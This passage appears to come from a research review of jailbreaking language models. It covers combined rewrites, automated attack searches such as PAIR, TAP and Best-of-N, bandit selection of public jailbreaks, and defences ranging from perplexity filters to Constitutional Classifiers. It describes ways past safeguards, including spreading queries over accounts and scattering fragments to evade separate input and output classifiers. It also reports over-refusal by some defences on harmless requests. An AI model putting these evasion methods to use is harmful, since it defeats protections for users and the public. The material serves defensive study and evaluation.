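Chance also affects which pairs pass, because the validity rule requires only that a pair's measured rate be higher than either member's, by any margin. If two transformations and their pair were all equally effective, each of the three would have the highest measured rate about a third of the time, so about a third of such pairs would pass by luck. Fewer than a third passed, even after the filter, which supports the main conclusion that many pairs are weaker than their better member. Some of the 7 to 18 pairs that passed may also have been lucky, and a fresh set of requests would be needed to find out which.

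The judge also adds some noise. The safety check agreed with the labels on 94.35% of answers in an outside labelled set. Most single transformations succeeded on under 20% of requests, and several on under 3%, so a few misjudged answers could change which transformation in a pair looked stronger.

The choice of models also limits the result. Bugnot and colleagues chose models that block direct requests but not every weak attack, since a model that refuses everything would reveal no interactions between transformations. That choice makes sense for studying interactions, but it makes the success rates useless as estimates for current models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were already old when the paper appeared.

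The attacker in the study was also simple. It applied two steps in a fixed order and could not learn from the model's replies, so Bugnot and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the threat. An attacker who used feedback to pick combinations would not need most of them to work. Three steps would give 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ordered combinations, or more than two million prompts across the three models. Longer chains might turn up combinations that no pair contains, though each extra rewrite could also lose an earlier change.

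### Searching a large set of combinations

*h4rm3l* shows how testers can find many attacks even when only a small share of combinations work well. Doumbouya and colleagues wrote a small programming language in which each transformation is a function that takes and returns text. An attack is a chain of these functions. Because the chain is not tied to a particular request, a tester can apply it to a thousand requests and measure its average success.

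A language model used the results of earlier chains to propose new ones for attacking six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Of the 15,891 attacks it produced, 2,656 (about 17%) had an estimated success rate of at least 40%, although the process was designed to find good attacks. This figure can't be compared with the 5% to 14% from Bugnot and colleagues, because an attack can reach 40% without outperforming the individual transformations it combines.

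The estimates are also rough. To save time during the search, Doumbouya and colleagues scored each attack on only five requests, so two successes gave an attack a 40% success rate. An attack with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at least twice about 26% of the time. The automated judge agreed with the human consensus on 78% of answers in a test sample, compared with 93% for individual people. The 2,656 attacks are best treated as candidates for further testing.

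For a more careful comparison, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring attacks for each of the six models, added 22 existing attacks and tried all 82 on every model. The best attacks on one model were rarely as effective on the others. Bugnot and colleagues likewise found that no pair improved on all three of the models they tested. Developers therefore learn little about their own model from a list of combinations that worked on another.

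### Combined tactics as training data

Users were combining tactics in jailbreak prompts before researchers automated the process. For *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) collected 16,854 jailbreak prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and used GPT-4 to list the tactics in each one. They found about 5,700 distinct tactics and an average of 6.3 per prompt. They had kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model and did not compare them with failed prompts, so the average doesn't show that using six tactics works better than using one.

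They then had language models rewrite harmful requests using random selections from these tactics, and discarded rewrites that were off topic or no longer harmful. On GPT-4, the method eventually succeeded on 79.9% of the requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR. The difference was larger when the goal was to find several distinct successful prompts for each request. Averaged over goals of one to five such prompts in 30 tries, the success rate was 60.1% for the method and 44.9% for PAIR. Combining tactics at random seems to have increased the variety of successful prompts more than the share of requests that succeeded.

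Variety is what safety training needs, if refusals extend only to the kinds of input that training covers. Jiang and colleagues used the method to build WildJailbreak, a public set of about 262,000 training examples. It contains plain harmful requests, composite harmful prompts that each apply two to seven tactics, and harmless counterparts of both. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on general data plus different parts of this set:

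| Safety data added | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, composite prompts | Attack success, human-written jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless composite prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Composite only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only, plain and composite | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

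The second row is good evidence for Wei and colleagues' coverage argument. Training on plain requests almost eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but the model still failed on more than half of the composite prompts. Here the researchers controlled the training data, which Wei and colleagues could not do with commercial models. Conversely, a model trained only on composite prompts still failed on about a fifth of the plain requests.

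The harmless examples were just as important. Without them, the model refused more than half of the harmless composite prompts, presumably because it had learned to treat the style of a jailbreak as a reason to refuse. A test with only harmful prompts would have ranked this model best on composite prompts.

The 1.7% success rate in the last row probably overstates the benefit of training, because the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. The human-written jailbreaks, which succeeded 14.0% of the time, are a better test of whether the training generalizes. The table shows that training on combinations helps against combinations. But because the composite prompts change wording and arrangement at the same time, it cannot show whether the model became robust to new wording, new arrangements or both.

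### Guard models and implicit intent

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) reused the WildJailbreak tactics on a larger scale. They extracted 912 sets of tactics and applied each set to 125 harmful requests, mostly about cyberattacks, which produced 114,000 prompts. They did not compare each set with its individual tactics, so their results cannot show whether combining tactics helped. The work is mainly relevant to guard models, a common kind of input and output filter.

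They conclude that guard models often miss harmful intent when a prompt only implies it. Their own counts, which also include about 900 prompts from another source, give a more mixed picture:

| Guard model | Plain requests flagged | Composed prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.7% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 32.1% | 61.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 1.8% | 60.0% |

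Llama Guard 3's results support the conclusion, since it flagged far fewer prompts after composition. Both versions of Prompt Guard flagged more, probably because the two products detect different things. Llama Guard classifies content by the harm it involves, which a story or a justification can obscure. Prompt Guard detects signs of an attempted jailbreak, such as an instruction to disregard the rules. Composing jailbreak tactics adds many of these signs to a plain request for malware, which has none on its own.

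Hossain and colleagues do not report how many prompts escaped both kinds of guard, which would show how well the two would work together. The share could be anywhere from none to about 40%. They also do not report how often the guards flagged harmless prompts written in the same style. The training results in *WildTeaming at Scale* suggest that such false positives are a real risk for any filter that reacts to style.

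Some of the composed prompts that Llama Guard labeled safe may have been harmless, because rewriting a request can weaken it or lose its point. Hossain and colleagues scored each composed prompt for how closely it kept the original meaning and how harmful it looked, and only about 21% reached the two upper tiers. The rest had changed too much, become too mild or stayed too explicit for the study's purposes, and the tier alone isn't enough to tell which.

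The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each of the 125 requests appears 912 times in different forms. More than half of the prompts fall under malware. If a guard model recognises one request, hundreds of results can change at once. This is especially true of the plain requests, where the same sentence is counted 912 times.

They also trained models to write composed prompts directly and reported attack success rates of 84% to 98% for these prompts. By the definitions used here, these are non-refusal rates, because the method only searches the answers for phrases typical of a refusal. When a separate judge assessed whether the answers were harmful, the rates were 40% to 46%. The judge's figures need checking, because the results for two of the three prompt-writing models are identical in every row of the table, which suggests a copying error.

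## Automated search for successful prompts

Automated search uses the model's replies to decide which prompt to try next, whereas Bugnot and colleagues tested fixed pairs of rewrites. Developers use it for automated red-teaming, in which software attacks a model to find its weaknesses, and attackers can run the same software.

Nearly all the methods share a loop:

1. Propose a candidate prompt.
2. Send it to the target model.
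3. Have a judge score the answer.
4. Keep, change or discard the candidate, depending on the score.
5. Stop after a success or when the budget runs out.

The budget is usually a number of queries to the target. Suppose a tester sends the pancake assistant a café story, gets a refusal, moves the story to a cookery school, and after several more changes gets a recipe on the seventh try. Six prompts failed before one worked, and a success rate means little unless it accounts for those failures.

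### What the methods change between tries

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacking model writes a new prompt after each failure, given the failed prompt, the target's answer and the score. The target's context does not include the earlier attempts. With at most 90 queries per request, PAIR succeeded on 48% of 100 requests against GPT-4, 73% against Gemini Pro and none against Claude 2.1.

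*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which turns PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. In each round, the attacking model writes several variants, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before the target sees them. The target answers the rest, and the best-scoring prompts go on to the next round. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR. On GPT-4 Turbo, success fell from 84% to 48% when the researchers allowed only one variant per round. Without the evaluator's filtering, success stayed within 12 points of full TAP's, but the number of queries nearly doubled. The evaluator has to read every variant, but its filtering means the provider of the target sees fewer suspicious prompts.

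Evolutionary methods keep a collection of prompts and make new ones by altering those that did well. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) starts with jailbreak templates written by people and never alters the question inserted into them. The paper acknowledges that a keyword filter may therefore still catch the question. AutoDAN (2023) needs full access to the target model's internals, according to Xu and colleagues, so an attacker cannot run it directly on a hosted commercial model.

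*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) searches for prompts that are varied as well as successful. It stores them in a grid whose axes might be the type of harm and the style of attack. For the pancake rule, the rows could be crêpes, blini and drop scones, and the columns a story, a false purpose and a set of fragments. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that each step picks a stored prompt and a target cell, and a model adapts the prompt to that cell. The new prompt then competes with the one already in the cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) argues that a cell can hold only one prompt, and that comparing prompts in pairs is slow and makes poor use of their scores.

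In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the characters of a request and sent the results until one worked, without using earlier tries to guide later ones. With up to 10,000 tries for each of 159 requests, they succeeded on 89% against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single try with the unmodified request had succeeded on only one of the 159 (0.6%) against Sonnet. Best-of-N tests lexical robustness, since the arrangement of the prompt stays the same.

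| Method | What changes between tries | What the search needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | The whole prompt, one rewrite at a time | An answer to read and score |
| TAP | The whole prompt, several rewrites at a time | Answers to read and score |
| GPTFuzzer | The template around a fixed question | Answers to classify as successes or failures |
| AutoDAN | Single tokens and longer passages | Internal signals |
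| Rainbow Teaming | The prompt, adapted to a chosen cell | Answers to compare |
| Best-of-N | The characters of the request | An answer that shows whether to stop |

Xu and colleagues classify five of these methods as needing feedback, though their comparison omits Rainbow Teaming. The methods need very different amounts, which matters to a defender who hopes to withhold feedback.

### What repetition does to a success rate

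Suppose every request has a success probability of 0.02 per try. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one success in fifty independent tries is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

Now suppose that half the requests have a 4% chance of succeeding on each try and the other half have no chance. The average success rate on the first try is still 2%. After fifty tries, about 87% of the vulnerable half will have succeeded at least once and none of the rest, or about 44% of all requests. In a third case, one request in fifty always succeeds and the others never do.

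| Requests | 1 try | 50 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have a probability of 2% | 2% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| Half have 4%, half have zero | 2% | 44% | 50% |
| One in fifty has 100%, the rest have zero | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Trying every request once gives an average success rate of 2% in all three cases. The top and bottom rows are the extremes. For a given average, repetition helps most when all requests are equally vulnerable and not at all when each request either always or never succeeds. A 2% success rate on one try can therefore become anything from 2% to 64% after fifty independent tries, and a tester has to measure success after several different numbers of tries to find out how much it rises.

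Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this reasoning to explain a puzzle in the Best-of-N data. For any one request, the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, N. But Hughes and colleagues had found that for the average success rate S over all requests, −log S fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, aN^(−b). Requests with tiny success probabilities cause this slower decline, because tries on easier requests succeed early and further gains in the average then depend on the hard ones.

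Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the number of requests with a near-zero probability of success also follows a power law. This fits the results for Llama 3 8B, whose success rate rose faster than a power law. Every request eventually succeeded against it, so it had no such group of hard requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law generally holds cleanly. It attributes the faster rise at large budgets to the limited size of the test sets. This is plausible because a finite set has a hardest request, and once all the others have succeeded, the curve depends only on that request.

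### Forecasting success at larger budgets

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the spread of probabilities to predict success at budgets too large to test. They assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If S(n) is the success rate after n tries, the forecast for a larger number N is

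S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 tries, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84% with α at 0.4 and 75% with α at 0.2. A larger α means the success rate rises faster with the number of tries, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite.

They measured 100 tries per request and used the results to forecast the outcome of 1,000 tries, across three attacks, two models and two judges. The average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 points for the simpler calculation that Shah and colleagues used for long contexts. That calculation's forecasts were never too high, because it assigns zero chance of success to any request that failed all 100 times.

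The same experiments also tested Best-of-N on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests according to one judge and 88.6% according to the other. Another attack, which uses a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, did better on the first try, but Best-of-N had overtaken it by the fifteenth and led by 92.6% to 75.2% after 1,000.

*SALSA* (2026) tested another suffix generator on a version of Llama 2. The generator's success rate rose from 5% with one try to 48% with 15, 84% with 50 and 96% with 100. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success on every request, the last three figures would be 54%, 92% and 99%. The measured rates are fairly close to these, so there can have been few requests on which the generator had no chance of success.

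Models also differ in how many queries a search needs. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) ran a multi-turn search against ten models and found a 27-fold difference between the most and least vulnerable. The search took fewer than 1,400 queries for 100 requests on highly vulnerable models and more than 24,000 on resistant ones, including calls to the attacking and judging models.

### How much skill it takes to choose an attack

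An attacker can choose from many public jailbreaks, but has to know which one suits the target. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, tested whether a simple learning algorithm could make that choice for a non-expert. They treated the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to spend some coins to find a good one.

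The algorithm chose from 70 known jailbreaks. For each harmful question, it picked one jailbreak, used it to send the question to the target, and recorded whether a judge called the answer harmful. It then adjusted how likely it was to pick that jailbreak again based on the judge's verdict. This took one query for each of 9,036 training questions, whereas trying every jailbreak on every question would have taken about 630,000. The researchers then applied the learned preferences to 1,239 new questions. They did this for 15 open-weight models, the largest with 120 billion parameters.

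With one try per question, the best highlighted algorithm had a success rate about 37 percentage points higher than random choice. On gpt-oss-20b it succeeded 49% of the time, while one of the jailbreaks that did best across all the models succeeded only 6% of the time. A novice who copied a popular jailbreak would therefore have done badly on that model. With five different jailbreaks per question, average success across the models reached 97%.

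The 97% compares with a baseline of about 44%, the share of questions to which the models gave answers judged harmful without any jailbreak. Repetition also accounts for some of the gain, since any method that works half the time on each independent try will succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time. The researchers had set the models to give the same reply whenever they received the same prompt, so repeating the plain question could not have helped, though it might in a product with some randomness in its replies.

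The paper also overstates the result of its test with weak jailbreaks. After the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks, several algorithms still succeeded about half the time, compared with 20% for random choice. But the plain questions succeeded 44% of the time, so the ten remaining jailbreaks added very little. The algorithms had mainly learned to avoid the jailbreaks that lowered the success rate. Another problem is that the judge, Gemma 3 27B, was also one of the target models, so it graded its own answers.

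The attacker may not need a bandit algorithm. With the same 9,036 queries, they could try each jailbreak on 129 randomly chosen questions and keep the best, with a typical error of about 4 percentage points in each estimated success rate. Shukla and colleagues dismiss this approach after a test in which it succeeded 5.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a bandit algorithm, but they used an order of questions picked to mislead it. A random order would have been a fairer test. If the simple approach works nearly as well, choosing a jailbreak takes even less skill than the paper claims.

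The attacker still needs a list of jailbreaks, a judge and thousands of practice questions. Without the practice phase, the bandit algorithms did much worse. But the attacker can practise on a different model from the target. Attacks on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 succeeded 87% of the time using preferences learned on the 12-billion version, 2 percentage points less than with preferences learned on the larger model itself. An attacker could therefore practise on an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no provider would see the failures.

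The only test on a commercial model was a small one on xAI's Grok, where preferences learned on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 21% of the time. That rate varied considerably with the settings and the time of day. The paper gives no rate for plain questions or random choice on Grok, so it is unclear how much the learning helped. The evidence that choosing a jailbreak takes little skill is good for open-weight models but weak for commercial ones. The study also did not test whether a non-expert could use the answers.

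### Errors that come from searching

A search optimises for whatever the judge scores as a success, including answers it scores wrongly. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers at random, a search with 90 tries per request will report a false success on about 60% of the requests that the model never answered.

Real judges don't err at random, though. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 hand-labelled answers and chose Llama Guard, which wrongly counted 7% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. If errors were random, a 7% rate would produce at least one false success in almost every search of 90 tries. Yet PAIR sent roughly 9,000 prompts to Claude 2.1, and Llama Guard counted none of the answers as jailbreaks. Its mistakes must be concentrated in certain kinds of answer, and a search could find prompts that produce those.

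False positives can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Best-of-N stops searching on a request once the judge marks an answer as a successful jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues read all the flagged answers and relabelled the judge's mistakes as failures, but the search on those requests had already ended, and a later try might have succeeded on some of them. They blame this for a misleading plateau in the results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

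Equal judge accuracy does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured success rate as

t × a + f × (1 − a),

where a is the true rate, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on one model, and t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the other.

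Another error is to treat a lucky sample as a reliable attack. When Hughes and colleagues reused prompts that had worked in Best-of-N, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. A developer who patches a model and replays such a prompt once would therefore see no harmful answer about 80% of the time, even if the patch did nothing. The developer would need 14 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

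Testers can also overcount tries by repeating the same one. If a model always gives the same reply to a prompt, sending that prompt many times counts as only one test. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to a request by the number of tries and reporting the median, which should be close to 1. It also uses an exact formula for the average position of the first success when stored tries are put in random order. If k of M tries succeeded, that average is (M + 1)/(k + 1), so two successes in 100 tries give about 34.

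### Comparing methods at unequal budgets

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison on Llama 2 in which one attack scored 89% and another, GCG, scored 31%. The first attack's score came from the most promising of 392 answers per request, while GCG's came from a single answer to its final prompt. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better.

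Repeating a request unchanged is a useful baseline, because repetition alone can explain a large share of an attack's success in one test and very little in another. Chouldechova and colleagues asked another version of Llama 2 the same 160 unaltered questions 50 times each, with its replies set to be highly random, and at least one try succeeded on 83% of them. Most of the jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored below 60% on that model with about 50 tries. But many of the 160 questions weren't harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), and a single plain try had succeeded on 31% in the earlier study. Hughes and colleagues, using harmful requests, found that random changes to the text did 3.5 to 22 times better than plain repetition over 500 tries.

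The average number of queries per success can also be misleading, because it leaves out failed searches. PAIR succeeded on only 3% of requests against Claude Instant 1.2, but the model looks easier to break than GPT-4 by this measure, with an average of 13.7 queries per success compared with 23.7. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) counts each failed search at its full budget. Applied to PAIR, this method gives an average of about 88 queries per request for the Claude model and 58 for GPT-4.

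### Raising the cost of a search

Limiting the number of tries reduces an attack's success rate, but the reduction can be much smaller than the cut in tries. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Best-of-N succeeded on 78% of requests with 10,000 tries and 41% with 100. A limit based on one attack may also be too high for another. Combining Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking reduced the tries needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274.

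Limiting the number of tries seems to help most on models that are already fairly robust. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used an evolutionary search and found that raising the limit from 10 to 20 tries added little on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, which were jailbroken early. Most of the gains on the gpt-oss models came between 10 and 50 tries, so a limit of 10 would have prevented them.

But a provider can't limit everyone to ten messages. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which is about copying a model through its answers, notes that attackers can get round rate limits, pay for a higher tier or spread their queries over several accounts, and argues that they have no reason to accept a smaller budget than a legitimate user gets. A limit for jailbreaks would therefore have to count suspicious attempts rather than all messages.

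Account-level detection does this by looking for repeated attempts and closing the account. *GPTFUZZER* lists the risk of getting blocked for frequent queries as one of its own limitations. A rough calculation shows how much detection could achieve. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability d. The chance of a success before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

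With p = 0.02 and d = 0.05, an attacker's chance of success is 29%, compared with 64% for fifty undisturbed tries. Raising d to 0.20 lowers it to 9%. With five accounts, however, the attacker's chance rises to 82% at d = 0.05 and 38% at d = 0.20. Detection is therefore much more effective if new accounts are expensive or the provider can link them. Query costs are not much of an obstacle, since Hughes and colleagues paid about $9 for the 100-try attack that succeeded on half their requests against GPT-4o. Honest users also complicate detection, because they often rephrase a question several times after a mistaken refusal.

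Withholding feedback is harder. A provider can hide internal signals such as token probabilities and give the same brief refusal every time, so that an attacker learns little from it. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model that could query the target and reason about the results succeeded more often than Best-of-N with the same number of queries, and its lead grew with the budget. Without useful feedback, such an attacker might do no better than random variation, though the experiment did not test uninformative refusals. Random variation would still work, because it needs only the successful answer, which a provider can't withhold without blocking it. Brief refusals also don't tell honest users what was wrong with their question.

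## Defences against composite prompts

Query limits and brief refusals slow an attacker's search, but they don't stop a prompt that works. To defend against such a prompt, a developer can filter it, filter the answer, or train the model to refuse in more situations. Some filters look for odd wording, which many automated attacks produce but which is absent from a prompt framed as an ordinary story, such as one about a café cook.

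### Perplexity filters and random changes

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text x with n tokens is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, while strings of unrelated word fragments have very high perplexity. The filter is therefore suited to detecting attacks such as GCG, which appends a machine-chosen string of tokens to a request. In the filter's original tests, nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Its developers acknowledged that it fails on prompts written by people.

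SmoothLLM changes the prompt instead of measuring it. It makes N copies, alters random characters in each, gets an answer to every copy and goes with the majority. GCG strings are fragile, so a few altered characters often make them useless, and the model then refuses the request as usual. Suppose the alterations break the attack in any one copy with probability α. If the copies are independent and N is even, the chance that the attack fails in at least half of them is

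Σ (N choose t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 to N.

With ten copies, this is about 99% for α = 0.8 but only 0.2% for α = 0.1. Misspelling some words in a café story leaves the story intact, so α is close to zero and the vote usually gives the same result as no defence.

### An audit with fluent attacks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues checked whether such defences work on fluent prompts. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, mostly role play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and sent them to six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and what they would expect if that assumption were false.

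The tests on single prompts covered three other defences besides the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM. Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt, up to half of it in this test, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies. Semantic Smoothing takes a vote over seven paraphrases.

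| Defence | Average attack success | What the audit reports about detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | Not applicable |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | No prompt exceeded the perplexity threshold; a separate token-ratio rule filtered 26.8% of records |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | No separate detection rate |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% | Every shortened version was unsafe in 15.7% of records, and none was in the rest |
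| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 10.7% | No separate detection rate |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.0% | No separate detection rate |

None of the five defences protected the models consistently. Without a defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while the prompts succeeded 56 times against Granite 4.1 and 24 times against Phi-4. Attack success therefore depended far more on the model than on the defence.

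The perplexity filter missed all 100 prompts, which is a clear failure. The reported total of zero detections in 3,000 records is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts each prompt at five thresholds for six models. The Erase-and-Check result is harder to interpret, because the audit counts 91 jailbreaks as missed even though every shortened version was unsafe, and the method's own rule is to block a prompt if even one version is unsafe.

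Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe, because the attack success rate rose in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. But five of those rises occurred with a perplexity filter or Erase-and-Check, which are designed to either block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so neither should be able to make an attack succeed. For example, success rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with Erase-and-Check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. If these defences worked as published, randomness in the models' replies or mistakes by the judge must have caused the five rises.

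With that much noise, the audit's main example of harm is also doubtful. SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. A single comparison would show a rise that large by chance about 3% of the time, but there were 30 comparisons. Self-Denoised Smoothing produced the largest change in the study, cutting the rate on Granite from 56% to 28%, but it raised the rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 36%.

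The audit doesn't give false refusal rates for these five defences because it used only attack prompts. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested SmoothLLM on harmless requests in *DoubtProbe*. It refused 95.0% of 805 ordinary instructions and 97.8% of 775 harmless requests that look suspicious, and it took about 14 times as long as the undefended model. SmoothLLM also stopped nearly all attacks in that study, with an average attack success rate of 0.4%, but it stopped almost none in the audit. The two versions evidently behaved very differently, so combining the audit's attack success rate with *DoubtProbe*'s false refusal rates would describe a defence that nobody has tested. Llama Guard 3 refused 83% of the same ordinary instructions, which would make it useless in any product, so part of the problem may be how Yin and colleagues set up the older defences.

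### Monitoring a whole conversation

The sixth defence in the audit monitors conversations, where an attacker can spread fragments over several messages. Pratap and colleagues gave each message a score ℓ, positive if it looked more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation and negative otherwise. They then kept a running total,

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ),

and raised an alarm when it reached a threshold. If each of four pancake questions scores 0.5 and the threshold is 1.5, the alarm comes at the third question. If each looks harmless and scores −0.2, the total stays at zero however many the user asks. The rule has a proof that it detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, but the proof assumes that attack messages have positive scores on average. Fragments that look harmless alone break that assumption.

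The monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of 2,526 successful attacks (12.1%). It also raised one in 523 of the 3,474 other conversations (15.1%), and the audit counts these as false alarms. But the paper describes the test conversations as attacks, and an alarm on an attack that the model resisted is hardly an error, so the 15.1% is a poor estimate of how often the monitor would interrupt an honest user.

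A keyword search produced the scores in half of the conversations and a language model produced them in the other half, but the audit doesn't report the two sets of results separately. If the successful attacks were evenly split and the language model raised all 306 correct alarms, it would have caught only about 24% of the successful attacks in its half. The original tests of this kind of monitor reported a 93% success rate, but the individual parts of those conversations were more suspicious.

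Overall, 42.1% of the attacks succeeded with the monitor running. The audit did not include a run without the monitor, so it's unclear how many attacks the monitor prevented. A model's resistance to one arrangement was a poor predictor of its resistance to another. DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3.1 had both refused all 100 single prompts, but 75.7% of the multi-message attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, compared with 5.0% against OLMo 3.1.

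### From separate filters to an exchange classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers filter text by its content instead of its wording. Anthropic writes plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed (the "constitution"), uses them to generate artificial training examples, and trains filters on those examples. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but forbid help with making the most dangerous chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

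That version had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and reconstruction attacks exploited the separation. In the pancake example, a user scatters pieces of the request through a long document, then asks the assistant to reassemble them and answer with code words for the ingredients. The input classifier finds only harmless pieces and the output classifier finds instructions that seem to be about mixing paint, because neither has the information that connects the two.

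An exchange classifier can interpret code words in the answer because it also reads the prompt that defines them. It first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier checks each small batch of tokens together with the prompt and everything written so far, and it can stop the answer partway through. The attack is also easier to detect because the model often reassembles the fragments at the start of its answer, in a form that resembles the ciphers in the classifier's training data. Cunningham and colleagues used their input classifier on whole exchanges without special training. This took about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of separate input and output classifiers, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

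To compare the designs, they paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks. The testers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk" vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of them, each with at least half the relevant detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Guarded model | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
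|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as the old system, but the counts are too small to show that it is harder to break. It received 24.5% of the two systems' combined queries and had two of their 15 serious vulnerabilities. If the systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 about one time in four.

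The same calculation for the final system and the old one gives about one in seven. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one, and chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer systems about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but the calculation treats every query as an equally good attempt, while testers refine one idea over many queries.

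Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test conditions for the last two systems. They gave testers sample questions and scoring guides, raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight target questions. Most of these changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which would make the low counts more impressive, but the new questions may have been harder.

The times that testers reported are weaker evidence. Four attacks on the old system got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. One attack can't establish a typical time, and the two systems guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters much more than the model behind it. The 100 hours may also be unusually long. The five serious vulnerabilities in the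 cascade took an average of 33 hours to find and the one in the final system took 30, though these attacks needed answers to only six questions.

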